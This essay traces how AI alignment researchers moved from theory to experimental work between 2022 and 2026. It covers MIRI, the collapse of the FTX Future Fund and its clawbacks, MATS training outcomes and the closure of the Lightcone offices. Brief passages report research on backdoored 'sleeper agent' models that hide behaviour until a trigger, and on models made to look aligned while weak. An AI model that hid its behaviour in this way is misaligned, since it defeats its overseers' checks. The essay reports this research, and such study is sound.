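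He had chosen these projects without comparing all the alternatives. In the same diary he wrote that he had put off deciding between empirical directions since leaving MIRI, and was only then planning a table of each one's chance of success and relevance to future systems. He did interpretability work through MATS and then joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, according to METR's page *Thomas Kwa*. By September 2026 he was at OpenAI, according to his LessWrong profile.

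Hebbar and Lucassen both went to Redwood Research. Their MATS profiles, *Vivek Hebbar* and *James Lucassen*, list their subjects as control, deception and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the result. Hebbar stayed interested in theory, and in early 2026 published posts on causation and on functional decision theory, an account of rational choice developed at MIRI.

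Larsen left to found an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy, according to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, and Barnett now works on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In September 2023 Barnett was asking himself whether, if MIRI was right, the technical problem was too hard and people should turn to communication and politics. He is the team's clearest case of someone leaving technical research because of pessimism, and he moved to policy rather than to experiments.

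Gillen kept working on theory as he grew more worried about language models. His profile describes his work as independent research on ontology identification, which asks how to connect a goal to the concepts a system actually uses. He had told Raemon that the most confused problems still seemed the most valuable to him because so few people worked on them. He also wanted to test his ability on similar but easier problems, so that he would know when to give up. He had been much more hopeful about language models when he left MATS. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he recalls believing then that they merely simulate text and that small amounts of further training would keep them safe, so that people could use them to build superhuman helpers. He had said so in public and later regretted it.

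### Evan Hubinger, Alex Turner and Abram Demski

Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic around the start of 2023, after three years as a research fellow. He said that he had nothing against MIRI, had not significantly changed his beliefs about AI safety and would continue to do theory. He was moving because current language models were becoming "quite scary" and he expected to do better theoretical and experimental work close to them. He acknowledged that Anthropic was making its models more capable and adding to competition between companies. But he leaned pessimistic about the overall risk, and he thought this could justify a gamble such as building leading models to study their safety and influence other companies.

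At Anthropic, Hubinger turned an idea from his theoretical work into experiments. He became head of Alignment Stress-Testing, according to his Effective Altruism Forum profile. By December 2024, when he appeared on episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, he had worked on two studies of model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given a flaw that researchers want to study. In one, *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in their instructions, then tested whether standard safety training removed the hidden behaviour. This lets researchers study deception before it arises by accident, but because they plant the behaviour themselves, the experiment cannot show how likely a model is to develop it in ordinary training. The interviewer also asked whether such models really represent the deception that theorists had in mind.

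Alex Turner came from a different branch of theory. In his doctoral work he proved that, in many simple environments where an agent can be shut down, most possible goals make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. His thesis contained 281 theorems. At the end of 2022 he switched to experiments, and by November 2023 he was at Google DeepMind. He said he switched because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect, because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong, and because Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that the arguing achieved little. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to use his theory to do something nobody else could do, and wait for people to ask how he had done it.

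Turner soon had results from a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. He measured how its internal activity differed when the cheese was present, and when he subtracted that difference while the network was running, the mouse ignored the cheese. With his MATS students he then steered a language model in a similar way, for example by adding the difference between its internal responses to "Love" and "Hate" to make its text more positive. Earlier in 2022 he had decided that the classic arguments for pessimism were badly flawed, especially the assumption that an AI would have a single fixed goal, so he had not moved to experiments out of agreement with MIRI's view of the problem. He later had doubts about his own theorems too, and in 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting one of the papers, in case it misled people about how trained systems behave.

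Abram Demski kept working on agent foundations even after losing his job in it. In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about whether such research would produce significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* was surprised, and asked why MIRI, which was now calling for a halt to frontier AI development, would not support the research that a halt was supposed to allow time for.

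In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on much as before. His main question was still the one behind the Löbian obstacle, and he hoped an answer would also show when people are justified in trusting an AI. He still believed confusion about basic concepts, including human values, was what held AI safety back. Like Kwa, he thought secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by cutting it off from feedback, and secret work had left him feeling burned out. His remedy was to write more in public and open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen. More than a month after losing his salary, he had no grant and was asking readers for monthly donations.

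### The case for experiments in 2023

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued publicly for experimental work in 2023. He compared alignment's roughly 300 technical researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on its scalable alignment team. He also argued that hardly any of the 300 were working on what he saw as the central problem, how to oversee models whose work is too difficult for people to check. For example, a future model helping to run a business might produce a long, intricate plan full of computer code. Nobody could check whether the plan broke the law, and asking the model would help only if there were some way to tell whether it answered honestly.

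Aschenbrenner reviewed the existing lines of research and found none of them adequate. He was very sceptical that abstract work like MIRI's could align real systems. He also doubted Christiano's new mathematical programme, since nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment and intuition. He thought interpretability was worth doing, but compared it to studying particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe when somebody is about to switch it on. He thought the closest thing to a workable plan was to use somewhat trustworthy models to help people supervise stronger ones. Because that plan relied on improvisation, he was embarrassed that the field had nothing better.

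He proposed devising methods that might still work on superhuman systems and testing them on current ones. He pointed to a recent attempt to detect whether a model is being honest without having people label its answers as true or false. This kind of experiment had barely been possible five years earlier. He wanted projects costing billions of dollars, staffed by the best machine-learning researchers.

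Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about the alignment field but optimistic that the problem could be solved. Like Christiano, he thought past failure proved little. He noted that the effort put into alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. He was confident mainly because he hoped the methods that had made AI capable would also work for alignment.

One reader criticized this hope, arguing that people, companies and countries disagree with each other, so an AI could not be aligned with all of them, and that expecting a solution encourages companies to press ahead. Another replied that alignment with everyone is too strict a standard, since an AI that followed the wishes of almost any ordinary person would still be an acceptable outcome. That reply does not answer the second objection. Even if alignment is solvable, confidence in a future solution can do harm if it speeds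 up development more than it speeds up safety research.

Kwa described a related trade-off in his dialogue with Bird Concept and Raemon. Some research advances alignment quickly but also makes AI much more capable, while other research advances alignment slowly and adds little capability. The faster kind produces a solution before anyone builds AGI if alignment is fairly easy, but if it is very hard, that research uses up the remaining time and does more harm than good. Aschenbrenner's case is therefore strongest for people who share his optimism. A pessimist needs a further reason to think that a given experiment will add more to researchers' understanding of safety than to AI capability.

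### The reasons people gave

The table sorts the reasons given in these accounts. The accounts come from a handful of people who chose to explain themselves publicly, so they show which motives existed but are weak evidence of how common each one was.

| Reason | Who gave it | Is it pessimism? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little feedback | Kwa, Demski | No |
| Too few experienced colleagues or mentors | Kwa | No |
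| Secrecy | Kwa, Demski | No |
| Poor odds of success in theory | Kwa, Soares and Yudkowsky | Yes, about one method |
| Too little time | Turner, Soares and Yudkowsky | Partly |
| Models had become worth studying | Hubinger, Kwa, Aschenbrenner | No |
| Pay | None of them | No |

The first three are complaints about working conditions. An optimist could make any of them, and Demski made two of them but stayed in theory. They weighed more heavily on Kwa because he was new to research. When he left MIRI, he advertised for collaborators with a doctorate or two papers at leading conferences. Experimental groups could offer him such colleagues and quicker results. MIRI's secrecy was linked to pessimism, since it rested on the fear that good ideas would speed up dangerous AI, but people left because of the problems the secrecy caused rather than the fear.

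Doubting that agent foundations would succeed is a narrow kind of pessimism, and people who were hopeful about alignment often shared it. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of people in the field, many respondents criticised MIRI, although nobody from MIRI was available to answer. Kwa guessed that alignment could succeed without theory getting far ahead of knowledge about real models. The belief that time was short is harder to classify as pessimism. Soares and Yudkowsky, who also believed the problem was lethal, ended MIRI's support for the team. Turner rejected much of their case but wanted to have a concrete effect while AI was moving fast.

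Better models gave people a reason to change direction, however pessimistic they were about alignment. Hubinger was fairly pessimistic before he moved and said that his beliefs had not changed, so pessimism alone cannot explain why he left when he did. The models, however, had changed. Kwa also noted that the field had more concrete research directions than ever.

None of these researchers named pay as a reason, but people seldom volunteer that motive, so this is only weak evidence that pay played no part. The issue arose later, when Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025 and accepted shares in the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he wrote that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see the shares lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he had taken the shares at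 all, since part of his job might be to judge whether a model was safe to release.

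## The collapse of FTX and the loss of funding, from November 2022

In the first half of 2022, some months before he joined Soares's team at MIRI, Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a new philanthropic fund that Sam Bankman-Fried and other FTX leaders financed to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In November FTX failed and the Fund closed. Many grantees did not know whether their money would arrive, or whether they would have to return what they had already received.

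### What the Future Fund paid for

The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), its staff promised to give away at least $100 million that year and said they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists five people on the team, including Nick Beckstead, who ran the Fund, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued for experimental alignment work in 2023.

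The Future Fund team wanted to find out how to give money away quickly. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets. Some received a few million dollars, but most budgets were closer to $100,000. Staff checked the regrantors' proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The Fund also held a three-week open call, which drew over 1,700 applications, and its staff chose some grants themselves. Beckstead (2022) reported the results to mid-June in *Future Fund June 2022 update*. The figures are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.

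| Route | All grants and investments | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All routes | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

This is about $38 million a month. AI received 15% of the total, less than biological risks ($30 million) or the effective altruism movement ($34 million).

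In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimates that the Fund had given about $20 million to AI safety by June and $32 million by August. The June figure matches the Fund's own total for AI, which may include some work with little connection to alignment, such as a $1 million grant for research on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers.

The August figure is harder to confirm. It implies another $12 million in about six weeks, a faster pace than before. The Fund's public list of grants in late July had only 112 entries, fewer than half the number it had made by June. The entries plainly about AI add up to roughly $14 million. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, mentions $30 million set aside for AI safety, which is close to McAleese's estimate of $32 million. McAleese warns that this estimate could be too high, because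 FTX may never have paid some of the grants.

The largest AI grant on the public list was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Ought hoped to learn how people could supervise a model's reasoning step by step, instead of judging only its final answer. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for alignment theory. Up to $490,000 went to the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course for as many as 100 students. Another $50,000 funded prizes in a contest to detect whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under hidden conditions. The FTX Future Fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety.

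About $1.7 million of the $14 million went to clearly theoretical alignment research. Almost all of that was Levine's grant, and the rest paid for a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy, one of the creators of infra-Bayesianism. Most of the other AI money went to experiments, tools and newcomers. The Fund's collapse therefore took more money from experimental work than from theory, so it cannot by itself explain why researchers moved from theory to experiments.

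### The events of November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's team resigned, probably on 10 November, the date given in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), which was published on the morning of the filing. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) gives the date as 11 November.

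In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the Fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. They said they regretted the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" this put grantees in, and offered to answer questions in their personal capacities.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now expected requests from many of the people FTX had been paying. Within days, it announced that it would raise its funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar it requires of a grant. If two funders with $60 million and $40 million together pay for the best $100 million of projects and the smaller one fails, the other can afford only the best $60 million, so the bar rises. Some of the people who lose their grants will have had no connection to the failed funder. If the remaining funder's investments also lose a sixth of their value, it can afford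 only $50 million and must raise the bar again.

Open Philanthropy was in much the same position. Its available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, while its spending and the number of people seeking money had grown. It had no precise formula for deciding what to fund, only guidance to staff on which requests to fund generously, examine carefully or reject. It said it might have to cut support for many projects, or for relatively few.

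Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, and expected the pause to last about a month. It planned to keep honouring existing commitments, consider urgent requests and prevent serious disruption to the main organisations it supported. It still made some AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records an award of $5.16 million that November, and its *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* (2022) records $625,000 in December for an organisation that develops new lines of safety research. Staff may have agreed to either grant before the pause.

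Readers of the announcement disagreed about how far the funding bar should rise. Some wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more for a year or so. They argued that the researchers and their ideas were as good as before, so an extra dollar would now do more good than usual. Others replied that a grant from FTX did not prove a project was worth funding, and that money saved now could pay for better work later. They suggested three-month exit grants to give people whose projects closed time to find something else. One reader proposed asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they had been most enthusiastic about, to make use of their judgement.

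The disagreement depends partly on whether a funder expects the lost money to be replaced. If new donors are likely to appear and lower the bar for grants in a few years, it makes sense to spend more now, when money is scarce. Otherwise, the bar should stay high.

### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

Some researchers had made plans that depended on FTX money they never received, and others had received money but were afraid to keep it. Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave a doctorate at the University of Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through, according to a Reuters report summarised by PYMNTS (2023), a financial news site.

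Grant recipients feared a clawback, in which a bankrupt firm's estate demands the return of money the firm paid out before it failed. The managers and lawyers who run the estate collect what remains for the firm's creditors. American law lets them pursue payments that the firm made while insolvent without getting something of similar value in return. A charity gives its donors nothing of similar financial value, so it has a weak defence even if it suspected nothing and has already spent the money.

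The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. In *Funding from FTX*, the center announced that it would set the money aside because the money morally, if perhaps not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It called the decision easy, since it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace the money. It recognised that the choice was harder for organisations that had spent their grants and could not easily raise more.

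The Center said it might reconsider returning its FTX grant if customers unexpectedly got all their money back. In October 2024 FTX won approval to repay them in full, according to Kharif (2024). The Center still returned the grant to the estate that year, less legal and administrative costs. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Center $1.25 million over two years, the same amount as the FTX grant, though this may be a coincidence.

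The largest settlement connected with the field was for $22.5 million and involved Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. According to *Habryka's quick takes*, the charity asked a court to approve returning everything it had received from FTX in 2022. A commenter who had read the court papers put the Long-Term Future Fund's part at about $750,000. Effective Ventures said it already had the money for the settlement, so its projects would not have to pay. Habryka guessed that the money came from Open Philanthropy. If so, millions of dollars that the field's largest donor could have spent on new work went towards settling FTX's debts.

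Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, also had a dispute with the FTX estate. Lightcone maintains LessWrong and ran shared offices for alignment researchers until 2023. It had received about $4 million in FTX grants and, according to Habryka, had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX failed. Lightcone offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer and later filed a complaint over payments made between March and October 2022.

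In October 2023, the FTX estate also asked a court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The Center does technical research and field-building.

Individuals with small grants were in less danger of being sued than many feared. In the Effective Ventures papers, the estate acknowledged that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost more than it recovered. But it had until November 2024 to file claims, so a cautious grantee had to keep the money in reserve for up to two years. After that date, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, anyone the estate had not sued was probably safe unless they had agreed to extend the deadline. Some grantees also felt they had no right to the money. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*,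 one grantee with $6,000 left concluded that, since the money was stolen, it should go back to the victims or to another cause.

McAleese's total of $32 million leaves out grants made after 1 August because recipients had to return many of them. But Effective Ventures repaid money from the whole of 2022, and the Alignment Research Center also returned its grant, so the field kept less than $32 million.

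### The size of the loss

Researchers did not lose the grants they had received and spent before November. The larger loss was the money the Fund would have given in 2023 and later, which nobody can measure directly. For comparison, McAleese estimates that the two largest remaining funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, spent about $46 million and $30 million respectively on AI safety in 2023.

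| Future Fund money for AI safety | Amount | Share of the two funders' 2023 spending |
|---|---|---|
| A year at the $100 million minimum, with 15% for AI | $15 million | 20% |
| Grants up to mid-June 2022 | $20 million | 26% |
| Grants up to August 2022 | $32 million | 42% |
| A year at the pace of March to July 2022 | $77 million | 101% |

The last row scales a five-month total of $32 million up to a full year. It is probably too high, because a new fund can begin with a backlog of good proposals and some of the Fund's grants covered several years. The first row may be too low, since the Fund had passed its $100 million minimum by June. The field's loss was plausibly equal to between a fifth and all of what its two main funders spent in 2023.

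Many of the cancelled plans were too vague to have been recorded in anyone's accounts. The Fund had reserved over $100 million for a six-month trial of regranting, but regrantors had used only $31 million by mid-June. Its staff thought the programme should probably continue in some form. They were also drafting prizes, looking for founders for projects they wanted to see, and planning to start a company themselves. Regrantors had been urging people to change careers and think bigger. Some of those people may have abandoned their plans in November before applying to anyone.

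### Small projects, AI companies and MIRI

People with small grants had the least protection. By June the Fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000. These were 45% of all its grants but cost only about $2 million, so other donors could have paid for them all. The regrantors, who had found the people, were harder to replace. The Fund's staff said they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects the regrantors chose.

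The Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place for these people to apply. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000, between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37% of applications. That rate falls between the 19% and 54% that McAleese gives for two rounds in 2021, so it does not show that grants had become harder to get. However, most of the period it covers came before FTX failed.

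The clearest signs of a funding shortage came later in 2023. In September Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, estimated that the fund would be $450,000 a month short over the next six months. This was partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting it directly and would now only match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that planned to give away $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn, received around 600 applications. ChatGPT had brought many new people into the field, so demand for grants would have risen even if FTX had survived.

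Proposals could go unfunded because nobody had time to assess them, as well as because money had run out. Ajeya Cotra said that September that all of Open Philanthropy's AI teams were short of staff, and she was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety. The Future Fund's network of regrantors had made this lack of time less of a problem, while Open Philanthropy's pause temporarily made it worse by adding to the queue. Tallinn's main funding vehicle, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replaced some of the lost money, giving $21 million in the first half of 2023, compared with about $18 million in all of 2022.

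AI companies with investors were much better protected, even Anthropic, in which FTX had put the most money. FTX's $500 million investment was more than fifteen times McAleese's estimate of the Future Fund's giving to AI safety. FTX had received shares in return, so when it failed, its estate could sell them to somebody else while Anthropic kept the cash. The shares became more attractive as other investors arrived. Google agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion, and the American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the estate wanted permission to sell its stake at "the most optimal and appropriate time."

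McAleese estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million on their safety teams in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied his guesses of team sizes by typical pay, then doubled the result to cover other costs. He estimated median pay at $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. Kwa's grant from the Future Fund, by comparison, works out at $150,000 a year, with no promise of renewal. Losing the Fund made independent research less secure just as companies were hiring, which gave people who had no doubts about alignment a reason to take a company job.

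MIRI was better protected from the loss of FTX money than most nonprofits. It does not appear on the Future Fund's public list, and its largest gift from 2021 was meant to last into 2025. Its leaders had lost confidence in their main research programme well before FTX failed, so MIRI's later move away from technical work is the clearest case of a change due to lost confidence rather than lost FTX money. Kettnaker's departure from his doctorate, which he left because the money never arrived, is the clearest case of a change due to lost funding alone.

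Most careers fall between these two, and the public record rarely shows which cause mattered more. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so someone who took a company job in early 2023 had seen funding fall and AI models improve within the same month. The fraud also shook trust in effective altruism and its donors, which could have led people to leave even if they were hopeful about alignment and had secure funding. Kwa had received FTX money, but he did not give lost funding as a reason for leaving theoretical work.

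A funder's bar depends on both how much money it has and what its staff think of the work, which makes the causes even harder to separate. A theorist turned down in 2023 might have been funded a year earlier, when more money was available, or might have been rejected because the funder no longer believed in theory. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund later wrote that Open Philanthropy considered most agent-foundations work below its bar. More money alone would not necessarily have changed that judgement, although some donors still backed such research. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $500,000 from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, for the Eisenstat Research Program, a theory project funded through MIRI.

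## Doubts about field-building, and people who left, 2022 to 2026

Pessimism about alignment gave people a reason to recruit more researchers, since only a few hundred were working on the problem. It also turned some people against recruiting, because they suspected that many newcomers would end up making AI more capable instead of safer. Oliver Habryka opened an office for the alignment field in 2021, but by October 2022 he feared that much of his own work had been bad for the world.

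### Training more researchers

One argument for field-building is that each recruit matters more in a small field. If every 1% increase in a field's researchers adds about the same amount of progress, whatever the field's size, what matters is how much a recruit adds in percentage terms. One person adds 0.33% to a field of 300, Aschenbrenner's figure for alignment in 2023, but only 0.001% to a field of 100,000, his figure for machine learning. An organiser who brings in ten people adds ten times as much as someone who takes up research. Newcomers might also bring new ideas, which the field needed if its existing research was inadequate, as Aschenbrenner argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. The argument from field size fails if, as Yudkowsky argued, extra resources would mostly produce noise.

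MATS, the programme through which Lucassen and Larsen reached Soares's team, began in the winter of 2021–22. By 2026 it offered newcomers twelve weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and $12,000 of computing, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied that summer and roughly 120 received offers. MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short.

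The table's data on the earliest groups come from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024). The data on the fifth group come from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, and the total comes from the 2026 advertisement.

| Intake | People | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| First four programmes, winter 2021–22 to summer 2023 | About 157 | Of 72 who answered a survey, 49% were working or interning on alignment and 29% were researching it independently |
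| Fifth programme, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 36 people took part in an extension, and 61% of extension scholars were working full-time on AI safety within five months |
| All programmes over four years | 446 | About 80% work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups |

These figures overstate what MATS achieved, since some of its alumni would have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked the fifth group what they might otherwise have done that winter, allowing several answers, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% a job at a technology company outside alignment. For those who might have done independent research, the programme offered better training more than a change of career.

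In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni replied to a later survey. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. Its analysis also puts the share employed at safety organisations at 83% to 100% in a table by cohort but at 50% to 80% or more in the summary, so the survey is a poor guide to that share.

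Critics worried about how much the newcomers knew. *Simon Lermen's Shortform* suggested a test, taken without the internet or a language model, with questions such as why training might give an AI unpredictable preferences, or why there might be only one critical try at alignment. Lermen thought that safety researchers were reading Christiano and Yudkowsky less at a time when judgement about what to study mattered more, since AI could do much of the routine research work.

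### The Lightcone offices

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related projects, and closed them on 24 March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the internal messages in which Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace, who helped to run the offices, explained the decision in January 2023.

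Lightcone's offices cost $70,000 a month in rent, about $35,000 in food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors. Adding perhaps $75,000 a year of staff time brings the total to about $1.4 million a year. The rent was around 1.5 times what it needed to be. Lightcone had started in a WeWork building, which let it open within three weeks, and then spent about a year deciding where to move. More than 100 people had roughly permanent access, and 500 to 600 used the offices at some point. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there, and MATS participants worked there too.

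Habryka had assumed that the community around AI alignment and effective altruism was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If so, giving it more resources and fixing its faults was among the most valuable things anyone could do. He had doubted this assumption "for a while, even before FTX", and posted a long list of his worries from October 2022 as evidence.

Habryka thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback would make unaligned systems look aligned while they were still weak. People would then take the problem less seriously, and the resulting products would draw a lot of money into AI. He found much alignment research hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable, and suspected that people liked to call their work both because this gave them credibility. He also thought that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly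 trying to make the subject look legitimate.

Other doubts were about discussing the danger at all, because warnings about AGI seemed to have made people more eager to build it. People who worried about AGI had produced a large share of the progress towards it, and Habryka thought they were much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher. He wanted the community to try to delay AI development, even if that meant conflict with the companies, but felt that the community could hardly discuss such plans.

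The rest of the list was about life in Berkeley. Researchers Habryka had thought promising a few years earlier now wanted to stay away. The offices had strengthened a social hierarchy that he did not believe in, and he had given in to pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". Influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or act against their authors, including for claiming that OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. He was also suspicious of his own motives, noting that people who feel left behind as their surroundings become more professional often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways.

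The list dates from October 2022, before FTX failed and before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither event can have prompted it. Only Habryka's word supports that date, but the contents fit it. The list does not mention FTX, and one of its complaints is that there was a lot more money and status around, which would have been odd in the months after the collapse.

The fraud at FTX then greatly reduced Habryka's trust in the community. He regarded it as an extreme case of habits he saw elsewhere, such as a lax attitude to honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results. It also changed how he saw Anthropic. He thought the company planned to build leading models so that it would have influence when AI became dangerous, and this plan depended on trusting its leaders. He wrote that he could judge their character only slightly better than he could judge that of FTX's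 leaders.

A member of the Lightcone team later commented that cost had little to do with the closure and that Open Philanthropy would probably have kept paying. The Future Fund's collapse therefore seems to have affected this decision mainly through lost trust, unlike the cases in which researchers lost their grants.

Pace had more practical reasons. Running two sites took too much staff time, and an office was hard to experiment with because Lightcone had promised people desks and then had to leave them alone. He would rather have met newcomers at a four-day workshop and invested in the best of them than hosted many MATS participants for two and a half months. He had hoped people would help one another become outstanding, but he saw few new collaborations except between people with a long history together.

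Pace also disliked what the wider community had become. More people seemed to be looking for an interesting, well-paid job. One interviewee often could not tell whether newcomers were curious about research or trying to work out how to be rewarded, because they asked the same questions either way. Another had joined the offices to help find "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", but admitted knowing little about Yudkowsky. Pace thought fewer than a dozen people had produced really great work. Yet over the previous year he had chosen whom to admit largely by their standing in the community, which he no longer trusted.

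Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations and 13 other users, and came away more hopeful about building something similar in future. Habryka and Pace had given up on supporting the community indiscriminately, but they kept building places for it to meet. Lightcone later turned a run-down Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven, which mostly hosts events and programmes, charges for most things, and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the Lightcone team.

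### Whether field-building speeds up AI

Field-building could bring dangerous AI closer in several ways. It gives companies trained staff. One of the two men wrote in the comments that "a huge component" of the offices had been getting people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Field-building also funds research, such as work on human feedback, that also improves products. And it spreads the idea that AGI is possible and important, which can inspire someone to found a company. Habryka believed that the community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

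The first route looks weak for a typical recruit. If a programme trained 100 people, and 80 went into alignment and 20 into making AI more capable, then on Aschenbrenner's figures alignment would grow by 27% and machine learning by 0.02%. The harm could still outweigh the benefit if a few of the 20 had an exceptional effect, for example by starting a leading company or inventing a method that everyone adopts. Average outcomes for alumni, such as those MATS reports, therefore cannot show whether a programme does more harm than good.

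Readers of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive because of the community. One estimated around five years in expectation. Another gave about a 3% chance that it was more than a decade. A third argued that an early start matters less than it seems, because video games and other industries would have kept making chips cheaper until somebody tried training large models on them. Even if the community had given AI a ten-year head start, this commenter expected a world without it to reach AGI less than four years after ours, and with less concern for safety. Someone else listed prominent researchers who they thought would have worked on AI anyway, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. Nobody in the thread offered a way to check these guesses.

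Several readers questioned the link to the offices themselves. One remembered the offices as a place where people thought it was bad to bring AGI closer, and could not see how they would lead to more AI companies. Pace compared his position to running a good recruitment department in a company whose chief executive is stealing, because the department still supplies the company with people. The comparison holds only if most of the benefit went to the parts of the community that Pace distrusted, and the messages include no figures for where the offices' users went next.

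Readers also questioned Habryka's claim about researchers who mainly wanted to make alignment look legitimate. In the comments, he estimated that they accounted for around 70% of the field's money and full-time staff. A reader called Thomas guessed 10% to 20%. Another reader thought the two were counting different people, since Habryka had in mind many grantees who went off to do doctorates, and Anthropic staff working on capabilities.

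Habryka had placed all of DeepMind's safety work in this category, partly because of conversations with Rohin Shah. Shah replied that such work took up about 10% of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams, and had taken up about 20% during one project on models that learn the wrong goal. He thought Habryka had probably mistaken a remark about that project for a description of the whole department, and Habryka agreed that this was quite possible. Shah also said that their real disagreement was over whether experiments on current models were useful, and someone who considers those experiments worthless will naturally look for another reason why people run them.

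One reader objected that the messages discussed only harms. A former MATS participant said they learned more than three times as fast in the offices as in a place with no other alignment researchers. Another reader argued that the money would do more in Europe. By this reader's estimate, a free office that made 30 people a third more productive added the equivalent of ten researchers, while the same monthly sum could support 50 new people in Europe. The reader had mistaken the annual cost of staff time for a monthly one, but correcting the error still leaves enough to support about 31 people. A member of the Lightcone team replied that giving people money mostly produces nothing, noise, or more of whatever the field already rewards. For instance, MATS participants had been encouraged to write good LessWrong posts, and only a few had produced great ones.

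The most basic objection came from a reader who had become much more optimistic about alignment and therefore thought the offices had done a lot of good. The trade-off that Kwa described for research also applies to recruits. An extra experimenter is worth having, even if they speed up AI, when alignment is fairly easy, but perhaps not when it is very hard. Pessimism is therefore a reason to recruit people only if they work on something that might solve the hard version of the problem, and Habryka complained that most of them did not.

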